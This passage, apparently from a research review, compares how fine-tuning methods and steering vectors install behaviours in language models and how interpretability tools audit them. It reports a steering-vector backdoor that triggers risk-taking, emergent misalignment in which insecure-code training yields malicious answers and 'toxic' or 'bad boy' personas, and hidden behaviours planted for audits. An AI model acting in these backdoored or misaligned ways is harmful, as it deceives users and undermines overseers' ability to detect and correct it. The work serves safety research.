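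That result alone doesn't show a constant push, because cosine similarity ignores length. In the rank-one example, strengths of 4.0 and 0.1 give parallel vectors of very different lengths, and a strength of 0 gives no vector. The researchers also took absolute values, which hides any change of sign. Their better evidence comes from an intervention in which they extracted the common direction from the update, fixed its length at the average and added it unconditionally to the original model. On the functions task, this matched LoRA in early layers, though with more variation between runs and worse generalisation overall. They also trained vectors directly by gradient descent, without LoRA. On the three tasks without a backdoor, these vectors did as well as the LoRA updates or better.

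In the locations and functions tasks, the researchers added these vectors only at the tokens of the code name, so the researchers determined when the vectors acted. When they retrained the vector for the same function with a different random seed, the new vector also worked but had a low cosine similarity with the old one. Two models trained by the same route can therefore learn different directions, so a low cosine similarity between vectors from two different routes does not necessarily mean that their mechanisms differ.

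The oddest result came from the backdoor task, where a vector added at the final token of every prompt made the model take risks only when the trigger was present. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent on new examples similar to the training ones, although neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report its trigger. The vector probably changes the final token's attention queries so that they match earlier tokens only if the trigger is there. Restoring the original queries at that token stopped the backdoor from working. So a constant vector cannot reproduce a conditional update within a layer, but it can produce conditional behaviour, because later layers respond to it differently when the trigger is present.

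The four tasks do not include the case closest to synthetic-document fine-tuning. In the experiment that introduced this kind of reasoning, a model was trained on descriptions of Pangolin, a chatbot that speaks German, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. Wang, Engels and colleagues mention that experiment but do not test whether a steering vector explains the result.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only vectors added to the residual stream. These vectors produced a large part of the improvement in reasoning that full fine-tuning achieved. Some of their effect was quite shallow, as the vector in the last layer mostly changed the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight, so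 it may not find the same solution.

Another experiment gives a reason to doubt that a trained behaviour amounts to a steering vector. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for recognising whether a text was in a model's training data. The researchers repeatedly resampled their data and re-estimated the direction that separated texts in the training data from other texts. The direction stayed nearly the same after supervised fine-tuning, with a consistency of 0.96, but its consistency was between 0.44 and 0.54 after reinforcement learning.

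Yet reinforcement learning had shifted the activations almost uniformly, with 78 to 95 per cent of the variance in the change along one direction. The shift was nearly the same for both kinds of text, so it couldn't distinguish them. A large constant vector in the activation difference may therefore have little to do with the behaviour the training installed. It is unclear whether this holds outside such an unusual task.

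### Emergent misalignment and the shared direction

Researchers have looked hardest for a common direction in emergent misalignment. Nadaf recounts the original finding, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It did so in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and in 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. A judging model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

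Turner and colleagues later produced the effect by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, in models as small as half a billion parameters. A single rank-one LoRA update was enough to produce it. Such an update can write along only one direction, which made a simple vector explanation plausible.

The phenomenon is less consistent than this account implies. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, insecure code produced misaligned answers at rates of 1.8 to 5.2 per cent, and the same code framed as educational produced them at rates of 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and sensitive to surface features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall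 rates often misbehaved in quite different ways.

The main claim of a shared direction comes from Soligo and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues subtracted average activations to get a misalignment direction from each of several models trained on different data. The directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Adding a direction to a model induced misalignment and removing it reduced misalignment, even when the direction came from another model. Nadaf found a similar result: models trained on the three advice datasets shared a direction at 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. All of these models learned from demonstrations, and Nadaf's used LoRA.

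*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. To see what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into millions of features, only a few of them active at a time. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning.

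Ten features controlled misalignment best, and the strongest seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of analysis in four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal.

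### Where the shared direction fails

Besides containing bad advice, the advice datasets share a format in which a user asks for a recommendation and the assistant gives one. Li and colleagues suspected that this format explained the agreement, so they also extracted directions from models trained on code. They then changed the format of some datasets while keeping the content, for example by turning medical advice into a Python function that returns it. The table gives the average cosine similarity between directions from pairs of models that share a starting point.

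| Base model | Trained on | Compared with a model trained on | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Medical advice written as code | 0.46 |
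| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice | Unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

In the cross-test on Olmo, the model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

Ablation can increase misbehaviour because it removes negative components along v as well as positive ones. If an activation has a dot product of −3 with v, ablation adds 3v to it. The medical model's activations may have been on the well-behaved side of the code model's direction, so that ablation removed something that had been suppressing misbehaviour. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they report the cross-removal for only one pair of models. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a single direction that controls misalignment wherever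 it arises.

These results can be reconciled with Nadaf's persona subspace, which code shared with three other domains. Nadaf extracted the subspace from the original model by telling it that the speaker was reckless or careful. A model can represent reckless speakers in the same way across subjects without every fine-tuning run using that representation. And the models behind Nadaf's figure of 0.90 all learned from advice, where Li and colleagues also found high agreement.

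Li and colleagues reject the persona account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, misbehaviour was worse on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil persona for every prompt. It is weaker evidence against a persona being part of the mechanism, because training could activate a persona more strongly on some prompts than on others.

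### Do different routes reach the same direction?

The comparisons so far are between datasets, and all of the training used demonstrations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance and for insecure code. Many of these runs produced broad misalignment. In its written reasoning, the model began to mention characters other than ChatGPT, including a "bad boy" persona.

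A reward is a single number and contains no text written by a misaligned author, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a character the model already represented. The starting model also mattered more with reinforcement learning than with demonstrations. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas demonstrations affected GPT-4o about equally with and without safety training. This difference fits the tendency of reinforcement learning to strengthen what a model already does.

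But this evidence doesn't establish that reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations strengthened the same feature. The feature analysis compared versions of GPT-4o trained on demonstrations, while the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from what o3-mini wrote. More recent work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), as described in Puri and Prakash's *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), is also about behaviour. It found that in open-weight models, reinforcement learning produced stronger misalignment than demonstrations did with the same number of samples, once a short warm-up had provided some bad answers to reward.

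Puri and Prakash compared training on demonstrations with DPO, using the same 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound advice, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the standard open-ended questions, demonstration training led to misaligned answers in 1.2 to 8 per cent of cases, while DPO led to none in 800.

The internal changes differed as well. In the original Llama model, the representations of a harmful answer and a sound answer to the same question were 19 degrees apart. Demonstrations reduced this angle to 8 or 9 degrees, while DPO increased it to between 51 and 56. In Qwen, demonstrations hardly changed the angle and DPO increased it by about 7 degrees. However, only demonstrations had produced the behaviour, so these are not two mechanisms for the same thing. DPO did make the harmful answer the likelier of the two for Llama in about 70 per cent of new pairs, more than after demonstrations,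 but this didn't show in what the model wrote.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. They averaged the difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models over 6,000 coding requests, then added the result to the original model's activations. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers, the fine-tuned model gave them 19.8 per cent of the time, and the steered model 23.3 per cent. The steered model's harmful answers also contained much less stray code than the fine-tuned model's. The same pattern appeared in all six models they tested. Averaging seems to have kept the broad effect of the fine-tuning but lost much of the narrow habit of writing code.

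This result does not establish that the fine-tuning amounted to that vector, because the steered model received three times the average difference. In a separate test of strengths, adding the vector at its natural size (α = 1) produced harmful answers to only 0.3 per cent of requests. Steering only a few layers may explain part of the shortfall, but the fine-tuned model probably also relied on changes that vary with the input. The benchmark is also a poor match for emergent misalignment, because it measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a vector that only weakened refusal would score well on it. The original studies asked innocent questions and got malicious answers.

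None of these experiments took a direction from a model trained with reinforcement learning and removed it from one trained on demonstrations. Even a clean positive result would leave a question open, as the rank-one update makes clear. Two training routes could produce the updates

b(a₁·x) and b(a₂·x)

which write along the same direction b. Removing b would abolish the behaviour in both models. But a₁ might respond to any question about food and a₂ only to a cheerful tone that the training chats happened to share. A shared direction does not show that the computation which activates it is shared.

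Haseeb and Tahir got closer to that computation by studying the three attention heads their models had in common, but they conclude only that these heads are partly interchangeable, not that they compute the same thing.

### Side effects and missing conditions

Fine-tuning on demonstrations penalises a model for garbled answers because the data contain fluent ones. Steering has no such constraint, so raising the steering strength α far enough makes the text incoherent. When Cao and colleagues tested different strengths, harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at α = 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to 12.8 per cent at 3 and to zero at 5. The rate fell because the answers became incoherent, not because the model recovered its good behaviour. Average coherence had dropped from 94 to 4 out of 100, and only four of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Any comparison between steering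 and training therefore has to match coherence as well as the expression rate.

Milder steering has drawbacks that are easier to miss. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, and chose the strongest setting that kept the drop in scores on three general tests within a fixed limit. Raj then checked each setting on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did, and raising it to five made little difference. Some settings that passed still harmed abilities that the three tests did not cover, and settings that worked on multiple-choice questions did not always work in free writing.

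The obvious alternative to steering a model is to give it a written instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including a written instruction, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts and 15 measures of success and harm. No steering method made the models express the concepts more strongly than the instruction did without also doing more damage overall. The damage tended to grow with the effect. With prompts in other languages, the steering often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

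One reason steering can work poorly is that a single vector may be a bad summary of the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works less well when the activation differences from individual pairs of examples point in different directions. The steering vector, which is the average of these differences, then matches none of them closely.

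A constant vector also acts where it isn't needed. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations by running the same answer with and without the instruction. For an instruction to flatter the user, the change was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) limited steering to a short span, sometimes only the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control and did less harm to other abilities. Later tokens can still attend to the steered ones, much as they attend to an instruction.

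Heyman and Vandeputte instead let the strength depend on the activation. Their method adds

α · max(0, w·h + k) · z

where z is the steering direction, and training sets the vector w and the number k so that the result imitates the effect of an instruction. Apart from the threshold, this is the rank-one update again, with w deciding when to act and z deciding what to add. It beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks, particularly when the comparison counted only coherent answers, and on two of them it compared well with the instruction itself.

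## Do equally strong behaviours look different inside?

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment compared datasets, and the few that compared training routes produced behaviours of very different strength. In the most direct test so far, Szablewski and colleagues trained the same behaviour into the same small model by several routes, adjusted the training until every version showed it about equally often, and measured how easily four interpretability tools could find it. The behaviour was far easier to find in some versions than in others, but no route was easiest or hardest every time.

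### Three behaviours, seven versions of each

The preference for Italian food was one of three behaviours. The second was a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, such as that the oven should be at 450°F and that the butter should come straight from the freezer. The third was a fixation on submarines in any military context. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks when the battleship Bismarck was launched, and the model adds a clause about U-boats blockading the Atlantic.

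For each behaviour, the researchers trained one version on documents, one on demonstrations and one with DPO. They also trained a second version of each, in which half of the training data was unrelated to the behaviour. All six started from a finished chat model.

The seventh version, integrated DPO, mixed the behaviour into general preference training instead of giving it a separate stage. This is closer to how a model might pick up an unplanned behaviour. OLMo-2-1B's developers published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat its original preference training, which used 378,301 answer pairs. They changed or added less than 2.5 per cent of the pairs to teach the behaviour. Gemma's data are not public, so they gave Gemma-3-1B an extra stage of training on a modified version of OLMo's preference data.

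Training seven versions of each of three behaviours into two base models produced 42 models. Repeating the cake runs on OLMo with two other data orders added 14, and retraining five submarine models on newly generated data added five, for a total of 61.

The trained models expressed each behaviour at similar rates. For cakes, OLMo's rate rose from 3.2 per cent before training to between 23.4 and 30.6 per cent, with the two document-trained models lowest. For submarines, it rose from 20.7 per cent to between 74.9 and 80.5 per cent. The submarine range leaves out the document-trained models because an investigator model could often guess their fixation without internal tools, using only their answers to unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues excluded them from the main comparison, along with their Gemma counterparts.

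### Four ways to read a model

In the main tests, all four tools analyse the activation difference δ between the trained model and a reference model. The reference for OLMo was the checkpoint before preference training, so δ contains the effects of ordinary preference training as well as those of the installed behaviour. The tools use text that is mostly or entirely unrelated to the behaviour, so they test whether a trace of Italian food is present when the text is not about food.

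The logit lens is the simplest of the four. A model computes its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a matrix W, called the unembedding matrix. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer:

p = softmax(Wδ)

If the most probable tokens are "submarine" and "naval", the behaviour is easy to identify. Szablewski and colleagues computed δ on 10,000 ordinary chats at three layers. A judging model marked which of the top 100 tokens at each position related to the behaviour. The score is the total probability of the marked tokens, averaged over positions.

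This can fail in early and middle layers, because later layers may still transform the activation. The Jacobian lens corrects for that. It estimates a matrix J, the average effect of a small change at the given layer on the final residual stream, and computes

p = softmax(WJδ)

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the row of W for "submarine" is (1, 0). The logit lens gives a difference of δ = (0, 2) a score of zero, because the two vectors are at right angles. If the later layers swap the two numbers, then Jδ = (2, 0), and the lens that uses J gives a score of 2. At the last layer, the two lenses agree because no later layers remain to change δ.

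The steering test adds the average δ to the trained model's own activations, at the highest strength that passes a coherence check. The model then answers 20 unrelated prompts, such as a request for a quiz about famous mountains. An investigator model that isn't told the behaviour compares the steered answers with unsteered ones and guesses what behaviour was trained in. A judge scores the guess from 1 to 5.

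An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers insert δ into the oracle's residual stream and ask the oracle what information δ contains. An investigator model reads 250 of the oracle's descriptions at a time and tries to name the behaviour. The score is the share of the investigator's answers that judges accept.

The two lens tests are more lenient than the other two because the judge is told which words to look for. An auditor who had never heard of the submarine fixation might have missed it even where the lens score is high.

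To estimate noise from false matches, the researchers applied the judge for one behaviour to models trained on another. The false-match rate stayed below 7 per cent for the activation oracle, but many logit-lens scores were no higher than the noise.

In an earlier version of the study, with 54 models, Szablewski and colleagues used sparse autoencoders as the fourth tool. They later dropped the autoencoders from the main results because only one of the 12 models they tested scored above the noise on unrelated prompts.

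### Large differences without a stable ranking

The table gives the logit-lens scores for OLMo, as the percentage of probability on words related to the behaviour. Each score is the highest value across the three layers.

| Version | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 2.4 | 0.04 | excluded |
| Documents, half unrelated data | 2.1 | 0.12 | excluded |
| Demonstrations | 0.04 | 0.09 | 68.7 |
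| Demonstrations, half unrelated data | 0.01 | 0.10 | 16.2 |
| DPO | 0.07 | 0.9 | 20.8 |
| DPO, half unrelated data | 0.03 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Integrated DPO | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The model trained only on demonstrations had a submarine score of 68.7 per cent, about 20 times the integrated model's 3.4 per cent, even though the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 80.5 per cent of answers, against 75.2 per cent). So how often the models mentioned submarines can't explain the difference.

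The ranking of the routes also changes from column to column. Documents left by far the clearest trace of the cake beliefs but almost none of the preference for Italian food, for which the three DPO versions scored highest. Integrated DPO scored lowest for submarines and highest for Italian food. Its high score for Italian food may be a fluke, however, because it comes from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues report that readings for this behaviour did not rise above the noise.

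The activation oracle and the steering test gave more consistent results for integrated DPO, which was the hardest or second-hardest version to read in almost every case, for both base models. The oracle's investigator identified the behaviour 10.8 per cent of the time for integrated models, compared with 41.1 per cent for all directly trained models. Integrated models may be harder to read because they learned the behaviour together with thousands of unrelated preferences. But the integrated runs for cakes and submarines on OLMo also used a quarter of the other runs' learning rate, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

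The ranking of the routes sometimes depended on the base model. It was similar on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but not for cakes, and the submarine results were mixed. A researcher who had tested only one of these models might have drawn a general conclusion, for example about demonstrations, that did not hold on the other.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the activation oracle's score twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference in the other four. Minder and colleagues had found that even a small amount of unrelated data made behaviours harder to read, so one would expect the half-and-half mixture used here to cause a larger drop. However, Szablewski and colleagues discovered after the experiments that about 36 per cent of the chat dataset used for mixing was duplicates, so the diluted models may have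 seen less varied data than intended.

The source of the training data also mattered. The original submarine data came from existing answer pairs, in which a language model had rewritten one answer to mention submarines. For the five retrained models, a language model wrote the questions and both answers from scratch. These models were harder to read with the logit lens and steering, by amounts that varied a lot between routes. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also had to change the learning rate and the number of examples to restore the expression rate. Even then, the rate for demonstrations with unrelated data fell from 76.6 to 67.8 per cent.

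By contrast, the order of the training data had little effect. The three cake models trained by each route usually had similar scores, and the few exceptions differed by much less than the routes did. This variation gives a baseline for comparing routes, but the tools rarely found the cake beliefs in any model, so the scores had little room to vary. Each version of the other two behaviours was trained only once per dataset and base model, so we don't know how much chance contributed to the 20-fold difference for submarines.

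The choice of reference model also affects the scores. When the activation oracle read the trained model's activations without subtracting a reference, its scores for Italian food were about the same for every route. The large differences appeared only after subtraction. When the reference was a repeat of OLMo's ordinary preference training instead of the earlier checkpoint, the results were often similar for the oracle and steering, but quite different for the logit lens.

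### Teaching the behaviour to another model

Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers. For example, a Gemma teacher with the submarine fixation answered military questions, and they trained a clean OLMo model on its answers. The student always came from the other model family, because models can pass traits to copies of themselves through text that seems unrelated. The researchers again matched expression rates, between each student and its teacher.

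With the activation oracle, the investigator identified the behaviour much less often in students of trained teachers (16.3 per cent of the time) than in directly trained models (41.1 per cent). The average rate was lower in the students for every behaviour in both model families, by 5.3 to 55 percentage points.

All of the students were trained on a teacher's answers, which is demonstration fine-tuning, but their scores depended on how the teacher had been trained. Students of DPO teachers averaged 5.6 per cent, those of document-trained teachers 21.7 per cent and those of demonstration-trained teachers 28.9 per cent. Since the students all had the same training objective, the difference probably comes from something in the teachers' answers.

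Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data have an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it learns the behaviour without the style. The share of training examples that show the behaviour could also matter. In direct demonstration training, every example about food showed the preference for Italian food. The researchers did not select the teachers' answers for the behaviour, so a teacher that recommended Italian food 12 per cent of the time produced about seven other answers for every Italian recommendation.

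Another group of students makes the second explanation less likely. Their teachers were told to show the behaviour rather than specially trained, and the researchers removed this instruction from the students' data. These students also trained on a mixture of answers with and without the behaviour, but the activation oracle read these students comparatively well. However, some of these students showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary text, so they are a poor match for the other students.

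### Damage to general ability

The differences may arise because some kinds of training do more harm to the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 19 of the OLMo models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a judging model grades chat answers out of 10. They also tested whether a judge could distinguish the trained model's reasoning on maths problems from the original model's.

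The damage varied a lot between routes. OLMo scored 5.34 on MT-Bench before it learned any of the behaviours. The three models trained with DPO on the behaviour alone scored practically the same, between 5.19 and 5.30, while the three trained on demonstrations mixed with unrelated chats scored between 3.79 and 4.15. In a separate check on the cake models, 22 to 25 per cent of the words decoded from the document-trained models' activation differences related to the behaviour, compared with almost none for the other routes.

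Wang and colleagues found that less damaged models were easier to read with the logit lens, though one might expect the opposite because training has changed a damaged model more. When they applied the lens to the trained models' raw activations, with no reference subtracted, models with higher MMLU scores showed more words related to their behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.76 for MMLU and 0.61 for MT-Bench, where 1 means that the two orders agree perfectly.

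This result doesn't explain the differences Szablewski and colleagues reported. The correlation between MMLU and the logit-lens score was only 0.16 with the reference subtracted, and neither version of the activation oracle showed a reliable relation with general ability. For submarines, the raw activations were more readable in the three DPO models, while the activation difference was most readable in the model trained on demonstrations alone.

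The raw scores are also tiny. For submarines, the relevant words had a total probability of about 0.07 to 0.09 per cent in the DPO models and 0.016 per cent in the demonstration models. In Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements, raw readings at that layer were no higher than the noise. Some of the words counted as relevant, such as "rail" and "defenders", are only loosely connected with submarines. They might come from the original model's vocabulary, which DPO disturbed less, rather than from the fixation.

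Even if the correlation is real, it mostly reflects a difference between the DPO models and the supervised ones. The DPO models usually scored higher on both ability and the raw logit lens, so any other property that separates the two groups would also correlate with readability.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence from Pando, a collection of models that decide whether to recommend a car according to a hidden rule. The original models learned from demonstrations consisting of a single "yes" or "no". They
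retrained 80 of the models with DPO on the same rules, to at least 95 per cent accuracy. The judge could pick out the original models' maths reasoning about 77 per cent of the time, but the retrained models' only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In a first analysis of the original models, rules were easier to recover from more capable models because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. The correlation was just as strong for an investigator that saw only ten of a model's decisions and had no other access to the model, so the model's general ability couldn't have affected the investigator's results.

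Comparing each model with its own retrained version removes this problem, because the rule stays the same. Models whose general ability recovered most also became more readable with the logit lens. Changes in ability and naturalness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the tool improved. In one model whose rule depended mostly on the brand of car, the word "BMW" rose from an average rank of 23 to 8 in the readings where BMW led to a "no". The investigator then included the brand in its guess in four of five runs, up from one.

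Only one of the nine tools showed this relation robustly. In a third set of models, the direction of the relation depended on the behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to make biased medical decisions, such as preferring low doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence. With the Jacobian lens, the dosage bias was easier to read in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), while the arthritis bias was harder to read in models that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). So the amount of damage a route does matters, but we can't tell from that alone whether a behaviour will be easier or harder to find.

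### Does DPO stay closer to the original model?

In the medical experiments, DPO also preserved more of the original model than demonstrations did. The DPO models kept a larger share of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions, by 10 to 17 percentage points depending on the bias. This comparison includes only models that had learned the bias to an acceptable degree.

Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO's advantage comes from comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself, which should discourage drift. They added an explicit KL penalty to demonstration training, but it changed medical accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so it did not reproduce the advantage. Learning rates could also explain the difference, since the DPO runs used rates about a tenth as high as the demonstration runs.

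Wang and colleagues also added a term to DPO in these runs that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, as demonstration training does. Without this term, the rate of the age bias, a preference for aggressive treatment of young patients, fell from 63 to 17 per cent, and many of the models trained at high learning rates repeated a single word or stopped after a few words. The runs that preserved the original model therefore combined two objectives at a low learning rate, which makes them weaker evidence about preference training alone.

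### Merging back towards the original

Wang and colleagues recommend repairing a model organism after training by averaging its weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the trained ones. Setting q = 1 leaves the trained weights unchanged, and setting q = 0 restores the original ones. A weight that training moved from 2.0 to 3.0 becomes 2.8 at q = 0.8. For a model trained with LoRA, this means multiplying the learned addition BA by q.

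Merging can repair a model without removing the behaviour because training often strengthens the behaviour more than is needed to produce it. Suppose the score of the biased answer minus that of the best alternative was −1 before training and +4 afterwards. If this difference changes linearly with q, it is still +3 at q = 0.8, so the model still gives the biased answer. It reaches zero only at q = 0.2. Real networks don't respond this evenly to changes in their weights, but the medical models behaved roughly like this. In one model with the age bias, the bias was about as common at q = 0.8 as before merging, and it fell below the researchers' threshold at q = 0.6. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy recovered and its reasoning became more natural again.

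Merging helped only slightly on average, because the DPO models were already close to the original. On a combined scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model, merging raised the scores from 0.958 to 0.970 for the age bias, from 0.982 to 0.987 for the dosage bias and from 0.980 to 0.983 for the arthritis bias.

Merging also helps show why readability and mechanism are different. A LoRA model at q = 0.8 has the same learned matrices as at q = 1, only scaled down. If a tool detected the behaviour before merging but failed to detect it afterwards, the most likely reason would be a weaker signal rather than a change in mechanism.

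### Readability and mechanism

If two models start from the same weights and a tool reads one much more easily than the other, that is evidence that their representations differ. That evidence doesn't show which computation causes the behaviour in either model, or whether the two computations differ.

With a rank-one update b(a·x), the same direction b can be easy to detect in one model and undetectable in another. Suppose b makes Italian dishes more likely in two models. On questions about food, a·x is 4 in both. On a request for a mountain quiz, it is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Tools that examine unrelated text will find b only in the first model, yet removing b would eliminate the preference in both. The models use the same direction to recommend Italian dishes, but they differ in when it is active.

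Two models could also get the same logit lens score despite having different mechanisms. One might mention submarines because it has stored the claim that it likes them, and the other because it writes as a retired naval officer, but δ could point towards the word "submarine" in both.

Of the four tools, only steering intervenes in the network. If adding δ makes the model write about submarines during a mountain quiz, then δ is enough to produce the topic. But the researchers add δ at a strength that training didn't produce, and they don't check whether the model still mentions submarines in military answers after removing δ. Neither study ran this kind of removal test, either within one model or across training routes.

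The results are therefore strong evidence against assuming that models with the same behaviour look alike inside. They don't show whether documents, demonstrations and DPO produce separate mechanisms or the same mechanism accompanied by different amounts of leakage, style and damage. They also cover only harmless behaviours in models of about one billion parameters, which may be too small for anything like strategic deception.

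As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have matched all four training routes on one behaviour and compared the resulting models internally. Szablewski and colleagues included every route except reinforcement learning, and they used steering vectors only to read behaviours, not to install them.

Training at least one of their behaviours with reinforcement learning looks feasible. OLMo already mentioned submarines in 20.7 per cent of its military answers before training. If every prompt had that same chance, about 84 per cent of groups of eight sampled answers would contain at least one to reward, so training could start without demonstrations. For Italian food, with a starting rate of 3 per cent, the figure would be about 22 per cent. The other models and their training data, which make up most of what a full cross-test needs, are already public.

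## Why are models trained on documents often easier to audit?

An auditor looks for hidden behaviours in a model without knowing what they are. When Szablewski and colleagues matched how often their models showed each behaviour, no training route was always the easiest to read. But in AuditBench, whose main models are about 70 times as large, an automated auditor found the same behaviours much more often when they came from documents than from demonstrations. The documents may have left a trace of their subject in the model, given the model a description of itself, or produced a different mechanism for the behaviour.

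### A trace of the topic in unrelated text

Most of the evidence for such traces comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a study of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of them had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and showed emergent misalignment. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers.

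Minder and colleagues averaged the activation difference δ in the middle layer over ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They used a method called Patchscope to turn δ into words. The model reads a prompt that repeats arbitrary words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a multiple of δ. Because the prompt repeats each word, the model tends to produce words that match whatever δ represents. At the most revealing of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of the 20 most likely words were related to the fine-tuning.

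They also steered the models by adding a multiple of δ at every token. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with false beliefs about cakes produced what looked like the start of a baking manual, and the model trained on risky financial advice produced text urging the reader to take three times the risk. The steered answers generally resembled the training data much more closely than the unsteered ones.

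An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. With the decoded words, the steered answers and up to five prompts of its own, it identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the models. Without the words and steered answers, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since naming baking was enough for a model with false beliefs about cakes. For such models, the two highest grades required the agent to identify some of the false claims themselves. It reached those grades for 30 per cent of the models with the extra evidence and 1 per cent without it.

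So the trace mostly reveals what the training data were about. It is also not specific to documents, since 13 of the 33 models were trained without any. The emergent misalignment models, which were trained on chats, produced slightly more relevant words than the others. All 33 models had narrow training data. Minder and colleagues found no clear trace when they compared three base models with their ordinary chat versions, whose training covers many subjects.

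### Why training leaves a constant bias

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Suppose the word "oven" has a probability of 0.1 per cent in ordinary text and 1 per cent in a set of documents about cakes. A model could learn when ovens are likely to come up, but it could also add 2.3 to the logit for "oven" everywhere. That multiplies the odds by ten and brings the probability to about 1 per cent. The same addition makes "oven" about ten times too likely in ordinary web text, but training only on cake documents never penalises this.

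To test the idea, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations along δ to their values in the original model. If v is δ scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h(fine-tuned) − ((h(fine-tuned) − h(base))·v)v

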